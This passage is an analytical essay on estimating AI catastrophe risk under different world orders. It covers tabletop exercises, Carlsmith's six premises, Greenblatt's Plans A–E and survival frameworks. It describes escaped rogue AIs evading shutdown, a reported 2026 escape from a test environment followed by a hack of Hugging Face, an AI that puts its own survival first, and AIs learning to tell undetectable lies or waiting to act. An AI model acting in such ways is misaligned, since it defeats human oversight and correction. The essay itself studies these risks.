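*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that rebuilt societies might be much more cautious about harmful technology, which is some reason to expect them to develop AI more safely. Which technologies they feared would presumably depend on what had gone wrong. The survivors' descendants might ban AI after an AI disaster but welcome it after a nuclear war, when they would be more likely to fear bombs, and either fear might fade over several centuries.

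A shortage of energy could also slow the second attempt. According to the same post, the first society to rebuild would probably have coal, but fossil fuels probably wouldn't be of much economic use to any later society. Slower growth might allow more time for safety research, if the society had the resources for it.

Other writers disagree about whether the survivors would have worse values. The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead suggest that values, and democracy in particular, would probably be worse after a collapse. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse* argues that they are too confident, because democracies would probably survive a collapse unusually well and a rebuilt civilisation would quite likely be democratic. It still argues that there would probably be less democracy on average than today, because today's world is unusually democratic.

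According to a comment on *Irrecoverable collapse*, a collapse might increase the risk of a later global dictatorship, or of worse values ending up in AI. One reply is that any world government would need advanced technology and a highly organised society, so most of the recovery would be over by the time one formed. That is true, but advanced AI would need the same kind of society, so a dictatorship that spread during the recovery might still be in power when the first AGI was built.

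Recovery would probably be uneven, too. The first region to rebuild its industry might have neighbours who were still mostly farmers. It would then have a much better chance of conquering the world before advanced AI existed than any country has now.

### An AI accident

Unlike a war or pandemic, an AI accident or failed takeover would be direct evidence that AI is unsafe. Such an event could make governments willing to act while leaving most of their institutions intact. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, countries took only five months to adopt a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents. But the treaty was narrow and didn't stop anyone from building reactors.

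The effect on trust would depend on whom governments blamed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. In the exercises, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

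Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks, which they could hardly do while also moving against it. Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised, but these would not have stopped the AI in other countries.

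The same accident could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous. Suppose the later risk of catastrophe would be 20% without an accident. If governments correctly blame the AI, they cooperate and the risk falls to 10%. If they blame one another, it rises to 40%. The accident then lowers the average risk only if the chance that they correctly blame the AI is more than two in three.

An easily contained accident might also make people overconfident. They could conclude that their defences work, when in fact the AI was too weak to get past them or acted too soon.

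### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play the leaders, companies and AIs involved in building superintelligence. Most follow its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, sometimes moved to a date between 2028 and 2030, and start a few months before AI automates AI research. Players do what they think their characters would do over six or seven turns, which cover about a year.

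Kokotajlo described the usual course of events to 80,000 Hours. The United States races China, American companies race each other, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other countries notice the danger late, and the public is angry but achieves little. People encourage the AIs to improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more, so by the end the AIs are superintelligent and could easily take over if they were misaligned.

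In one game, AIs from several companies warned that they probably could not align the next generation and recommended a pause. The chief executives told them to go faster, because otherwise a rival would win.

Leaders in the games often change course after a shock, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then cooperate to shut everything down, usually too late. Three or four games ended in a similar way, with the situation unresolved. Countries had closed most data centres and were working out how to restart AI development slowly and openly, while the United States, China or both ran secret projects on a small number of smuggled chips. The escaped AI that had prompted the shutdown was still moving between groups of laptops to avoid the police.

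The organisers ran out of time, so nobody knows who would have won. The rogue AI was the smartest mind on the planet but had little computing power and needed human allies. The countries had nearly all the chips but struggled to coordinate. A shock can evidently produce an agreement in these games, but it may leave the world with an escaped AI and governments cheating on the agreement.

About ten other games began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A, and players had to work out the details. These went much better on average, but Kokotajlo recalled some that went badly. In roughly two games, the countries limited computing power without making research transparent. They made little progress on alignment over several years, partly because few people could work with the AIs. A new US administration then removed the limits and raced to superintelligence,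 and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

These games are a poor way to estimate probabilities, because the share that end in AI takeover depends partly on what the organisers or players already believe about alignment. In some, the person playing the AIs decided whether they were misaligned. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes rolling dice to determine the values of the AI he played, and getting one that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Rolling dice prevents the player from choosing the ending, but somebody still has to decide what each roll means.

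Most games also start by assuming that AI is about to automate its own development, so they cannot show how likely this is or what would happen if it took another 20 years. Some were part of the research for *AI 2027*, which helps explain why they resemble it. No player can plan like a superintelligence, as Adler admits of his own plans.

Comparing the two kinds of game is more informative than counting takeovers, since the same organisation ran both. But the Plan A games start with leaders who already want a deal, so they are some evidence that such a deal would help, but they don't show that a war or an accident would lead to one.

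Gruetzemacher and colleagues give some independent support. In games of Intelligence Rising, good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors, and government policy was usually slow and reactive. Countries that were losing often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, deception was common. This evidence has similar weaknesses, because it comes from the reflections of three facilitators who had spent years running games about AI risk.

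### The incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 were small, real versions of the shocks in these games. In the best known, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo thinks this incident combined behaviours that had previously appeared separately. He expects future AIs with longer-term goals to fail much more ambitiously.

Some people changed their minds after the Hugging Face incident. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a long-time LessWrong reader recalls finding Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but doing little about them. Until the incident, the writer still doubted that humanity could go extinct or seriously lose control of AI within a few years. One account from someone who already followed the subject is weak evidence about everyone else. But by September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* was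 reporting that such warnings were entering the mainstream.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training, and Anthropic later introduced its six-week training delay and 14-day waiting period. Governments mostly talked about the incidents. The US Senate heard testimony, and the United States and China announced a channel for discussing future incidents.

Both companies slowed down voluntarily, and neither stopped trying to build more capable AI. In November, the speed limit Amodei proposed had still not become American law. Investors and rivals were still pressing both companies to build quickly, and Axios points out that some of the rivals' powerful models are free to download.

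In the tabletop exercises, leaders agreed to a global shutdown only after much more alarming events, such as an AI escaping and staying free. Smaller incidents in 2026 led to short delays and more discussion, which fits that pattern. The comparison is rough, because the companies had other reasons to slow down and governments may still act. But if only a much worse accident would persuade governments to stop AI development, the AI that caused it would probably be much harder to contain.

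## How a condition is built into a risk estimate

Any overall estimate of AI risk depends on assumptions about how likely wars, accidents, treaties and a single dominant actor are, even if the forecaster never considered them. Axios defines "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for such an estimate, as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That definition doesn't specify a date or what the world will be like when the most dangerous systems arrive, so two people who both say 20% may be imagining very different futures.

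### Weighting the possible worlds

The law of total probability makes these assumptions explicit. It extends the weighted average of singleton and multipolar worlds to any number of world orders:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world order) × P(catastrophe | world order)

The symbol Σ means "the sum over every world order on the list". Here is an example with invented figures, which classifies each world just before anyone builds an AI capable of taking over:

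| World order | Probability | Risk in that world | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival powers, economy much like today's | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Rival powers, economy transformed by AI | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Verified US–China deal | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Aftermath of a great-power war | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Singleton under human control | 5% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 20.9% |

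The singleton hardly affects the total risk because it is unlikely. If the risk under a singleton were 50% instead of 8%, the total would rise only to 23%.

An overall estimate therefore reveals very little about what the forecaster thinks of singletons. If someone puts the overall risk at 20% and the chance of a singleton at 5%, their estimate of the risk in a multipolar world must be between 15.8% and 21.1%, but their estimate of the risk under a singleton could be anything from 0% to 100%.

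### Carlsmith's six premises

It is easier to see how a condition changes an estimate when the estimate's parts are stated separately. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder.

His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

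| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
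| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that do not fit all six premises. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic inputs, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%.

The original figures are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, this time without giving a deadline. The first premise is probably the most outdated, since few people in 2026 would put the chance of AI of this kind by 2070 at only 65%. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping the other four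 probabilities unchanged gives 9.9%.

The argument relies on the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of the thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument.

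If Thorstad is right, the risk of takeover is lower in every world order, so a singleton would reduce it by less. Suppose a singleton is estimated to cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but both figures are five times too high. The actual cut would be from 4% to 2%. A reduction of two percentage points, instead of ten, might not be worth even a small added chance of permanent tyranny.

### Which premises a singleton changes

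A singleton could make the first premise false for a while by banning APS systems. It would only partly weaken the second. Carlsmith's reasons for deploying such a system include keeping up with a competitor and stopping someone else from deploying first, which require a rival, but also profit, prestige and solving social problems, which do not.

The third premise is partly about engineering, which no government can change by decree. But it also depends on which systems look attractive to deploy, and a developer with no rivals has less reason to deploy a system it has doubts about.

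The fourth premise depends on how many developers there are and how reckless the worst of them is. Carlsmith's 65% estimate for this premise partly reflects pessimism about international coordination, which a single dominant actor would not need.

The fifth premise could become more likely. In Carlsmith's account, a power-seeking AI might have to face independent defenders, and a singleton that used the same AI everywhere would lose those defenders.

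As an illustration, suppose a singleton halves the third probability, from 40% to 20%, but raises the fifth from 40% to 60%:

65% × 80% × 20% × 65% × 60% × 95% ≈ 3.9%

The risk falls only from 5.1% to 3.9%. Halving the third probability alone would have reduced it to 2.6%, so the loss of independent defenders cancels half the benefit. If the fifth probability rose to 80%, the whole benefit would be lost. If the singleton also reduced the fourth probability from 65% to 45%, the risk would fall from 3.9% to 2.7%.

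These inputs are guesses, but the example shows why a forecaster must reconsider every premise, including those that make a singleton look worse. This is difficult, and Carlsmith warns that even in his original argument, people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true and adjust the later ones accordingly.

One reviewer of Carlsmith's report had a more basic objection to its six premises, which encourage readers to ask whether some particular group of AI systems will disempower humanity. The reviewer thought it better to ask whether humanity will reach a lasting state in which nobody deploys such systems, because while many developers can build them, avoiding one disaster only leads to the next risk. Carlsmith agreed that this state mattered, but thought that estimating the chance of a good outcome more generally would bring in human misuse and many other matters outside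 his report.

A singleton might be one such lasting state. The six premises can represent it only indirectly, by changing several probabilities at once.

### Averages inside a premise

Researchers who turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive computer model met a similar problem at a workshop. Even if alignment is hard, a careful developer may already have deployed an aligned APS system by the time a reckless one releases a misaligned system. The fourth probability therefore has to be an average over quite different situations. With invented weights, Carlsmith's 65% might be made up like this:

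| Situation | Weight | Chance of $1 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI is already deployed for defence | 30% | 40% |
| No aligned APS systems exist, but earlier accidents have led to a strong response | 20% | 50% |
| Misaligned AI improves too suddenly for anyone to respond | 20% | 95% |
| Progress is gradual, but every APS system is misaligned | 30% | 80% |

A different world order would change the weights. If a cautious singleton changed them to 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the average would fall from 65% to 51.5%, even if each situation remained as dangerous as before. A single number doesn't show the effect of the weights, so two experts who disagree about premise 4 may actually disagree about whether aligned AI will come first.

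Another model, from 2023, explicitly separates AI catastrophes in which one superintelligence came to dominate from those in which several did. It also sorts them by how intense the competition was, how fast AI improved, and whether the AI was aligned. By its figures, one superintelligence dominates in about half of the catastrophes.

It would be easy to misread this as the risk in a world dominated by one AI. But the model begins by assuming that a catastrophe happens, so the figure is P(one dominant AI | catastrophe), which is the wrong way round. Bayes' rule reverses it:

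P(catastrophe | one dominant AI) = P(one dominant AI | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) ÷ P(one dominant AI)

The model gives a 26% probability of an AI catastrophe if AGI exists by 2070, including disasters from which humanity could recover. It has no estimate of how common worlds dominated by one AI are when no catastrophe happens, so it cannot show whether those worlds are more dangerous than the others. The risk in them would be 52% if they make up a quarter of all worlds with AGI, and 17% if they make up three-quarters.

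### When the singleton is itself the catastrophe

Even with good inputs, four errors can spoil a comparison between a singleton and a multipolar world. One is to count misaligned AIs as singletons. They qualify under Bostrom's definition if they have defeated every rival, but an AI takeover has then already happened, so the catastrophe is true almost by definition. (Carlsmith's sixth premise leaves a 5% chance that such a future would not be an existential catastrophe.)

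Imagine 100 worlds with a singleton. In 20 of them the singleton is a misaligned AI, which already counts as a catastrophe. People control the other 80, and 8 of those later end in catastrophe. The risk under a singleton is 28% across all 100 worlds, but 10% across the 80 that people control. Someone deciding whether to support a world government needs the 10% figure.

This mistake is easy to make because writers on AI risk often use "unipolar" to describe a world that a single misaligned AI has taken over. Carlsmith adds that people could lose control just as completely to many AIs as to one. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless today even though no single person or institution rules the world.

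The 2023 model's worlds with one dominant superintelligence also include both aligned and misaligned AIs, so they are little help in estimating the risk under a dominant human government. A forecaster can avoid this problem by classifying each world by its state before any AI could take over, and by not giving misaligned AI singletons their own category. Those singletons then count as catastrophes in whichever kind of world produced them.

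### Whether tyranny counts

A singleton can look safer or more dangerous depending on which catastrophes a forecaster includes. In this invented example, no world suffers both disasters:

| | Multipolar world | Singleton |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 15% | 8% |
| Permanent human tyranny maintained with AI | 2% | 12% |
| Total | 17% | 20% |

The singleton nearly halves the risk of takeover, but it is the more dangerous of the two if we also count tyranny. Carlsmith's six premises would cover only the first row, because he leaves out cases in which AI "systems empower human actors in the wrong ways". This is reasonable in a report about misaligned AI, but it means nobody can use his total to judge whether a world government would be safer overall.

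The omission could be large. In the 2023 model, the probability of an existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, is about 12%, and only half of that comes from humans losing control of AI. The other half includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and stable totalitarian rule.

Carlsmith considers the same trade-off in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks it is unclear whether a body like a world government would be desirable "even if it would significantly lower alignment risks", because of the dangers of centralised power.

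People also disagree about whether a lasting tyranny destroys humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of that potential, but Carlsmith points out that this definition is hard to apply to a totalitarian government that could choose to build a wonderful future but is very unlikely to. Humanity's potential survives under such a government if it includes every future the rulers could choose, but is mostly gone if it includes only reasonably likely ones. The safest course is to report the risks of takeover and tyranny separately, so that readers can add them up under whichever definition they prefer.

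### When danger causes unity

Singletons may be more common in worlds where AI has already proved dangerous. Governments might unite after a terrifying accident but see no reason to do so if all went well. The singleton would then be associated with danger it did not cause.

This can even make a useful singleton look harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds, and AI is obviously dangerous in 200 of them. Those worlds have a 40% risk of catastrophe if they remain divided, and half of them form a singleton. The other 800 have a 10% risk if they remain divided, and only 5% of them form a singleton. In both groups, a singleton halves the risk:

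| | Worlds with a singleton | Catastrophes | Divided worlds | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious danger | 100 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Less obvious danger | 40 | 2 | 760 | 76 |
| All worlds | 140 | 22 | 860 | 116 |

Every world in the example would be safer with a singleton. If all 1,000 worlds formed singletons, there would be 80 catastrophes, compared with 160 if none did. But the risk is 15.7% in worlds with a singleton and 13.5% in divided ones, so anyone comparing those two figures would conclude that singletons slightly increase the risk.

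The association could also run the other way. Visible danger may lead developers to take more care even without a singleton, while hidden misalignment might both prevent unity and kill everyone. Care that visible danger had already prompted would then be attributed to the singletons.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the idea that perceived danger leads to calls for unity. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, so he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Carlsmith also expects political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

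To estimate the effect of a singleton, a forecaster has to compare worlds in which the technical danger is the same. Carlsmith does something like this in an example about two rival countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if his own country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% if the rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Alignment is equally difficult in all three cases, so the differences in risk come from what the countries do.

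Even so, the 10% estimate would be wrong for a world in which the two countries had slowed down because they discovered that alignment was unusually hard.

### What survival reveals

If AI has transformed a world without a catastrophe, that is evidence about how dangerous AI is. Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence should change a risk estimate.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the first transition to powerful AI and then faces a later risk of 5%. If it is hard, the chance of surviving the transition is 50% and the later risk is 50%. Before the transition, the estimate of the later risk is the average of the two later risks, 27.5%.

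Survival makes it more likely that alignment was easy:

P(easy | survival) = (0.5 × 95%) ÷ (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50%) = 47.5 ÷ 72.5 ≈ 65.5%

The probability that alignment is hard falls to about 34.5%, so the later risk is now 65.5% × 5% + 34.5% × 50%, or about 20.5%.

So the estimate falls by seven percentage points, from 27.5% to 20.5%, although nobody has made AI safer. A forecaster who concluded from this drop that economic transformation protects people would be mistaking evidence of lower risk for a cause of it. Comparing the 20.5% with the total risk would be even more misleading, because it leaves out every world that had a catastrophe at the first stage. The total chance of a catastrophe at one stage or the other, estimated from the beginning, is 42.4%.

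How far the estimate should move depends on how hard the test was:

| Chance of surviving the first transition if alignment is hard | Later risk, given survival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 26.9% |
| 95% | 27.5% |

In the last row, humanity is as likely to survive when alignment is hard as when it is easy, so survival is no evidence of how hard alignment is. This could happen if the early systems were too weak to take over, or if they were misaligned but waiting to act.

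Near misses should also affect the estimate. Suppose that among the worlds that survive, 80% of those where alignment is hard have a serious AI accident on the way, compared with 20% of those where it is easy. In the original example, people in a world that survives but has such an accident should raise their estimate of the later risk from 27.5% to 35.5%. The accident might also persuade them to reduce that risk, but Carlsmith warns that their repairs may be superficial. For instance, if developers punish an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only lies that they cannot detect.

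### Deadlines and hidden conditions

Estimating risk only up to a fixed date can make a delay look like a solution. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. If a world government banned APS systems until 2080, the risk by 2070 under his argument would be zero, even if a catastrophe followed in 2081. A less effective ban that halved the first probability in his argument would cut his original estimate to 2.6%, but the figure would not show whether the ban had prevented catastrophes or postponed them. Carlsmith says that later dates would give higher numbers.

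Many estimates avoid this problem by assuming that AGI is built. Treating only Carlsmith's first premise as certain raises his original estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. But assuming AGI hides the benefit of delay. Suppose that by 2070 AGI exists in 90 of 100 divided worlds and in 30 of 100 worlds with a singleton. If it causes a catastrophe in a fifth of the worlds where it exists, 18 of the divided worlds and 6 of the singleton worlds have a catastrophe. Given AGI, however, the risk is 20% in both groups, so the singleton seems to make no difference.

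Assuming AGI by a certain date also changes which worlds the estimate describes. If the probability of a singleton is 20% overall, it falls to 7.7% among worlds that have AGI by 2070, because most singletons have not built it by then. The effect is stronger for earlier dates. Assuming AGI by 2030 comes close to specifying a world of competing companies and rival states, while assuming only that AGI arrives eventually includes worlds in which a treaty, a war or a world government delayed it for a century.

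The 2023 model shows how easily this can enter a calculation unnoticed. The modellers took a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from a public forecasting site and divided it by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get their 26%. This is correct only if every one of those catastrophes happens in a world that has AGI by 2070. If a singleton delayed AGI until 2080 and then lost control of it, the calculation would wrongly count the resulting catastrophe as one in a world that had AGI by 2070.

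A definition can also include a condition that is easy to miss. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems requires them to be good at tasks that bring significant power "in today's world". In 2021, an AI that could hack better than any human would clearly have met that requirement. If AI systems defended every important computer, the same skill might bring hardly any power.

His threshold of $1 trillion of damage also assumes an economy like that of 2021, when $1 trillion was about 1% of world output and roughly the damage done by six Hurricane Katrinas. After the 200-fold growth in the *AI 2040* scenario, it would be about 0.005% of output. Losses that hardly anyone noticed could then make the fourth premise true, and the 40% chance that such damage leads to the loss of human control would be far too high.

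## What published conditional estimates say

Most published estimates of AI risk do not specify a world order. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) is a partial exception. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the risk of AI takeover at five levels of political will, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort.

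### Five levels of political will

The levels differ mainly in how much time developers have for safety work and who provides it. In Plan A, countries cooperate for about ten years, invest heavily in safety and keep the takeoff slow. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months for alignment, then quickly hands the work over to AIs, perhaps messily. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power and little support from its employer. In Plan E, hardly anyone works on safety.

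Charbel Raphael, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, posted a table that combines Greenblatt's risks with a probability for each plan:

| Plan | Time or effort for safety | Probability of the plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | A small team | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
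| E | Almost none | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | | 100% | | 38.15% |

Plans D and E together account for 60% of the probability but more than 80% of the risk. If better politics moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, Plan D's contribution to the total risk would fall from 20.25% to 15.75%, and Plan A's would rise from 0.35% to 1.05%. The total would fall by 3.8 points, to about 34%.

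Less ambitious changes would achieve much of this. Moving the same ten points from Plan D to Plan C would cut the total by 2.5 points, and moving them from Plan E to Plan D would cut it by 3. Moving them from Plan C to Plan A would cut it by only 1.3. This fits Greenblatt's conclusion that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

The same arithmetic limits how much a singleton could improve on Plan A. If a world government removed the risk of AI takeover entirely, moving ten percentage points of probability to it from Plan D would cut the total risk by 4.5 points, only 0.7 more than moving them to Plan A. That advantage would disappear if the world government were seven points more likely than Plan A to end in permanent tyranny.

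But this depends on Greenblatt's view that a lead of a few months, used well, removes much of the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo is more pessimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough, because developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes restart training with a different design. If the risk under Plan C were 40% instead of 20%, the total risk would rise to 43%, and moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan C to Plan A would lower the total by 3.3 points instead of 1.3. Long delays, including any that a singleton could impose, would then reduce the risk by much more.

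Charbel Raphael also disputes the 13% for Plan B, doubting that the United States could spend one to three years on safety while China kept developing AI. Greenblatt replied briefly that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then prompted Anthropic's model Claude to re-estimate the risk as a superforecaster would, and its output was about 27%, with a 90% confidence interval of 15% to 45%.

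That change alone would add 1.4 points to the total. It would also make Plan B riskier than Plan C, which seems odd, and Claude then applied the same doubt about China to Plans C and D. Claude's figure is weak evidence because Claude had only the two sides' arguments and no new data. The objection is still a good one, because a lead that depends on sabotage lasts only as long as the sabotage works. Sabotage could also start a war, which an estimate of takeover risk leaves out.

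### Kokotajlo's 15% and Greenblatt's 7%

Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which changes the meaning of several of the letters. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Plan B is now to fight China, Plan C is to use up America's lead and Plan D is to race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* also adds Plan S, a complete shutdown, and drops Plan E. Greenblatt's 2025 percentages therefore do not necessarily apply to the 2026 plans with the same letters.

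The *AI 2040* team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Greenblatt says that it isn't likely to happen but seems worth pushing for. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. (With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the risk is about 17%.)

Kokotajlo thinks that if the plan failed, the most likely cause would be regulators approving an AI system they wrongly believed was safe. He worries about this most in the first years of the deal, before regulators have gained experience and scientists have had time to study the systems. His next concern is that the deal might break down, though he thinks this would leave the world no worse off than if there had never been a deal, and perhaps better off, because people would understand AI better by then. Forethought's calculations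 of the speed of a renewed race give some reason to doubt that the world would be no worse off.

His 15% is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but the two estimates may be compatible because they cover different outcomes. Greenblatt's figure covers only AI takeover. "Total catastrophe" presumably also includes permanent human dictatorship, since *AI 2040* treats global dictatorship and human extinction as the two outcomes to avoid. If Plan A carried a 7% risk of AI takeover and a separate 8% risk of permanent dictatorship, both estimates would be right.

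The conditions may differ too. Greenblatt's Plan A provides about ten years of cooperation, whereas the United States and China could sign the 2026 deal and abandon it after three. Suppose the risk is 7% if the deal lasts and 45%, Greenblatt's figure for his Plan D, if it collapses. A one-in-five chance of collapse would then give:

80% × 7% + 20% × 45% = 14.6%

That is almost exactly Kokotajlo's estimate, without any dictatorships and without any disagreement about how hard alignment is.

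Leaving out dictatorship could change an estimate a lot. Charbel Raphael puts about 40% on something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, but only about 10% on a direct takeover by scheming AI after safeguards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes the default course of AI development as highly likely to end in catastrophe and lists authoritarian lock-in among the main dangers, alongside loss of control, misuse and war.

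Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic overall than his 15% estimate for Plan A suggests. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on humanity under current conditions, and that people will not solve these problems in time. If "more likely than not" means at least 50% and applies to every future without Plan A, the total risk is at least 43% given a 20% chance of Plan A and at least 48% given a 5% chance.

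That calculation equates "Plan A or something like it" with Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen, so the 5–20% range might include many deals without it. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, such deals sometimes ended in takeover. Greenblatt says Plan A would still work reasonably well if governments carried it out only partly, but he considers verification and very strong transparency its core. The 15% may therefore be too low for the kind of deal governments are most likely to sign.

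### Futures in which AI rules and people survive

The forecaster Peter Wildeford includes a singleton in his list of possible futures. He gives a 9% probability to a world in which an unaligned AI, acting on its own initiative, controls a singleton, and 1% to a world in which such an AI has driven humanity extinct. So he thinks people would probably survive such a takeover, at least for a while.

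One reader asked what would be happening to the survivors. The AI might be taking decades to kill everyone, or its abilities might have reached a limit that left people economically useful. It might share enough human values to want to keep people around, or have stored some of them as digital copies. The reader considered such a future an existential catastrophe even without extinction. That seems right in most of these cases, because humanity has probably lost most of its potential if it survives only as long as a misaligned AI allows.

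Wildeford's 9% is the probability that a misaligned AI singleton forms, not the risk if a singleton forms. Calculating the share of singletons that are misaligned AIs also requires the probability of every other kind, such as a world government or an aligned AI. That share would be half if the other kinds had a combined probability of 9%, and a fifth if they had 36%.

He also gives an estimate conditional on technology instead of world order. If what he calls "minimal menace AI" exists by the end of 2070, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe attributable to it within the next 100 years at 28%. This estimate covers a century and doesn't specify who is in charge, so it is little evidence about whether a singleton would reduce the risk.

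Whether Wildeford's 9% counts as doom depends on how doom is defined. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count three outcomes as failing to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a loss of control in which AI systems rule politically but leave people much freedom in their private lives.

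Someone who accepted both of Wildeford's percentages could therefore put the risk of AI takeover at around 10% and the risk of doom, as these three philosophers define it, at 1%. The gap would be smaller if some AI singletons spared people but did not leave them free.

### A ban as a route to survival

Cappelen and his co-authors approach the risk by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

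- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one of these four stories holds, so the probability of doom is the probability that all four fail. Each story's chance of holding must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance were 50%, the probability of doom would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Lowering it to 1% would require each chance to be about 68%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out any significant risk.

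Cappelen and his co-authors see three obstacles to a ban. Humanity would struggle to agree that AI is an existential threat. Even if it did agree, many people and organisations would still have powerful reasons to build AI. And no single participant can stop a race. In this framework, a singleton would remove the third obstacle and could punish anyone who built AI anyway, but its leaders might still not believe in the danger.

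If a singleton raised the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 80% and changed nothing else, the probability of doom would fall from about 6% to 2.5%. If it also made oversight certain to fail, for instance because all the inspectors worked for a government that refused to hear bad news, the probability would fall only to 5%.

However, the ban in this framework has to last a very long time, since the three philosophers consider survival over a few thousand years. They describe several versions of the ban. Governments could allow today's AI but forbid anything more powerful, although the boundary would be unclear. They could also ban machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. Enforcement might rely on controls on chips, treaties like those against chemical weapons, or a strong taboo like the one against human cloning.

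Few governments have lasted 300 years, so a singleton would have to be extraordinarily stable to enforce any of these bans for thousands of years. If a shorter ban gave researchers time to solve alignment, the benefit would appear in this framework as a higher chance that alignment works.

### Tournaments, surveys and forecasting sites

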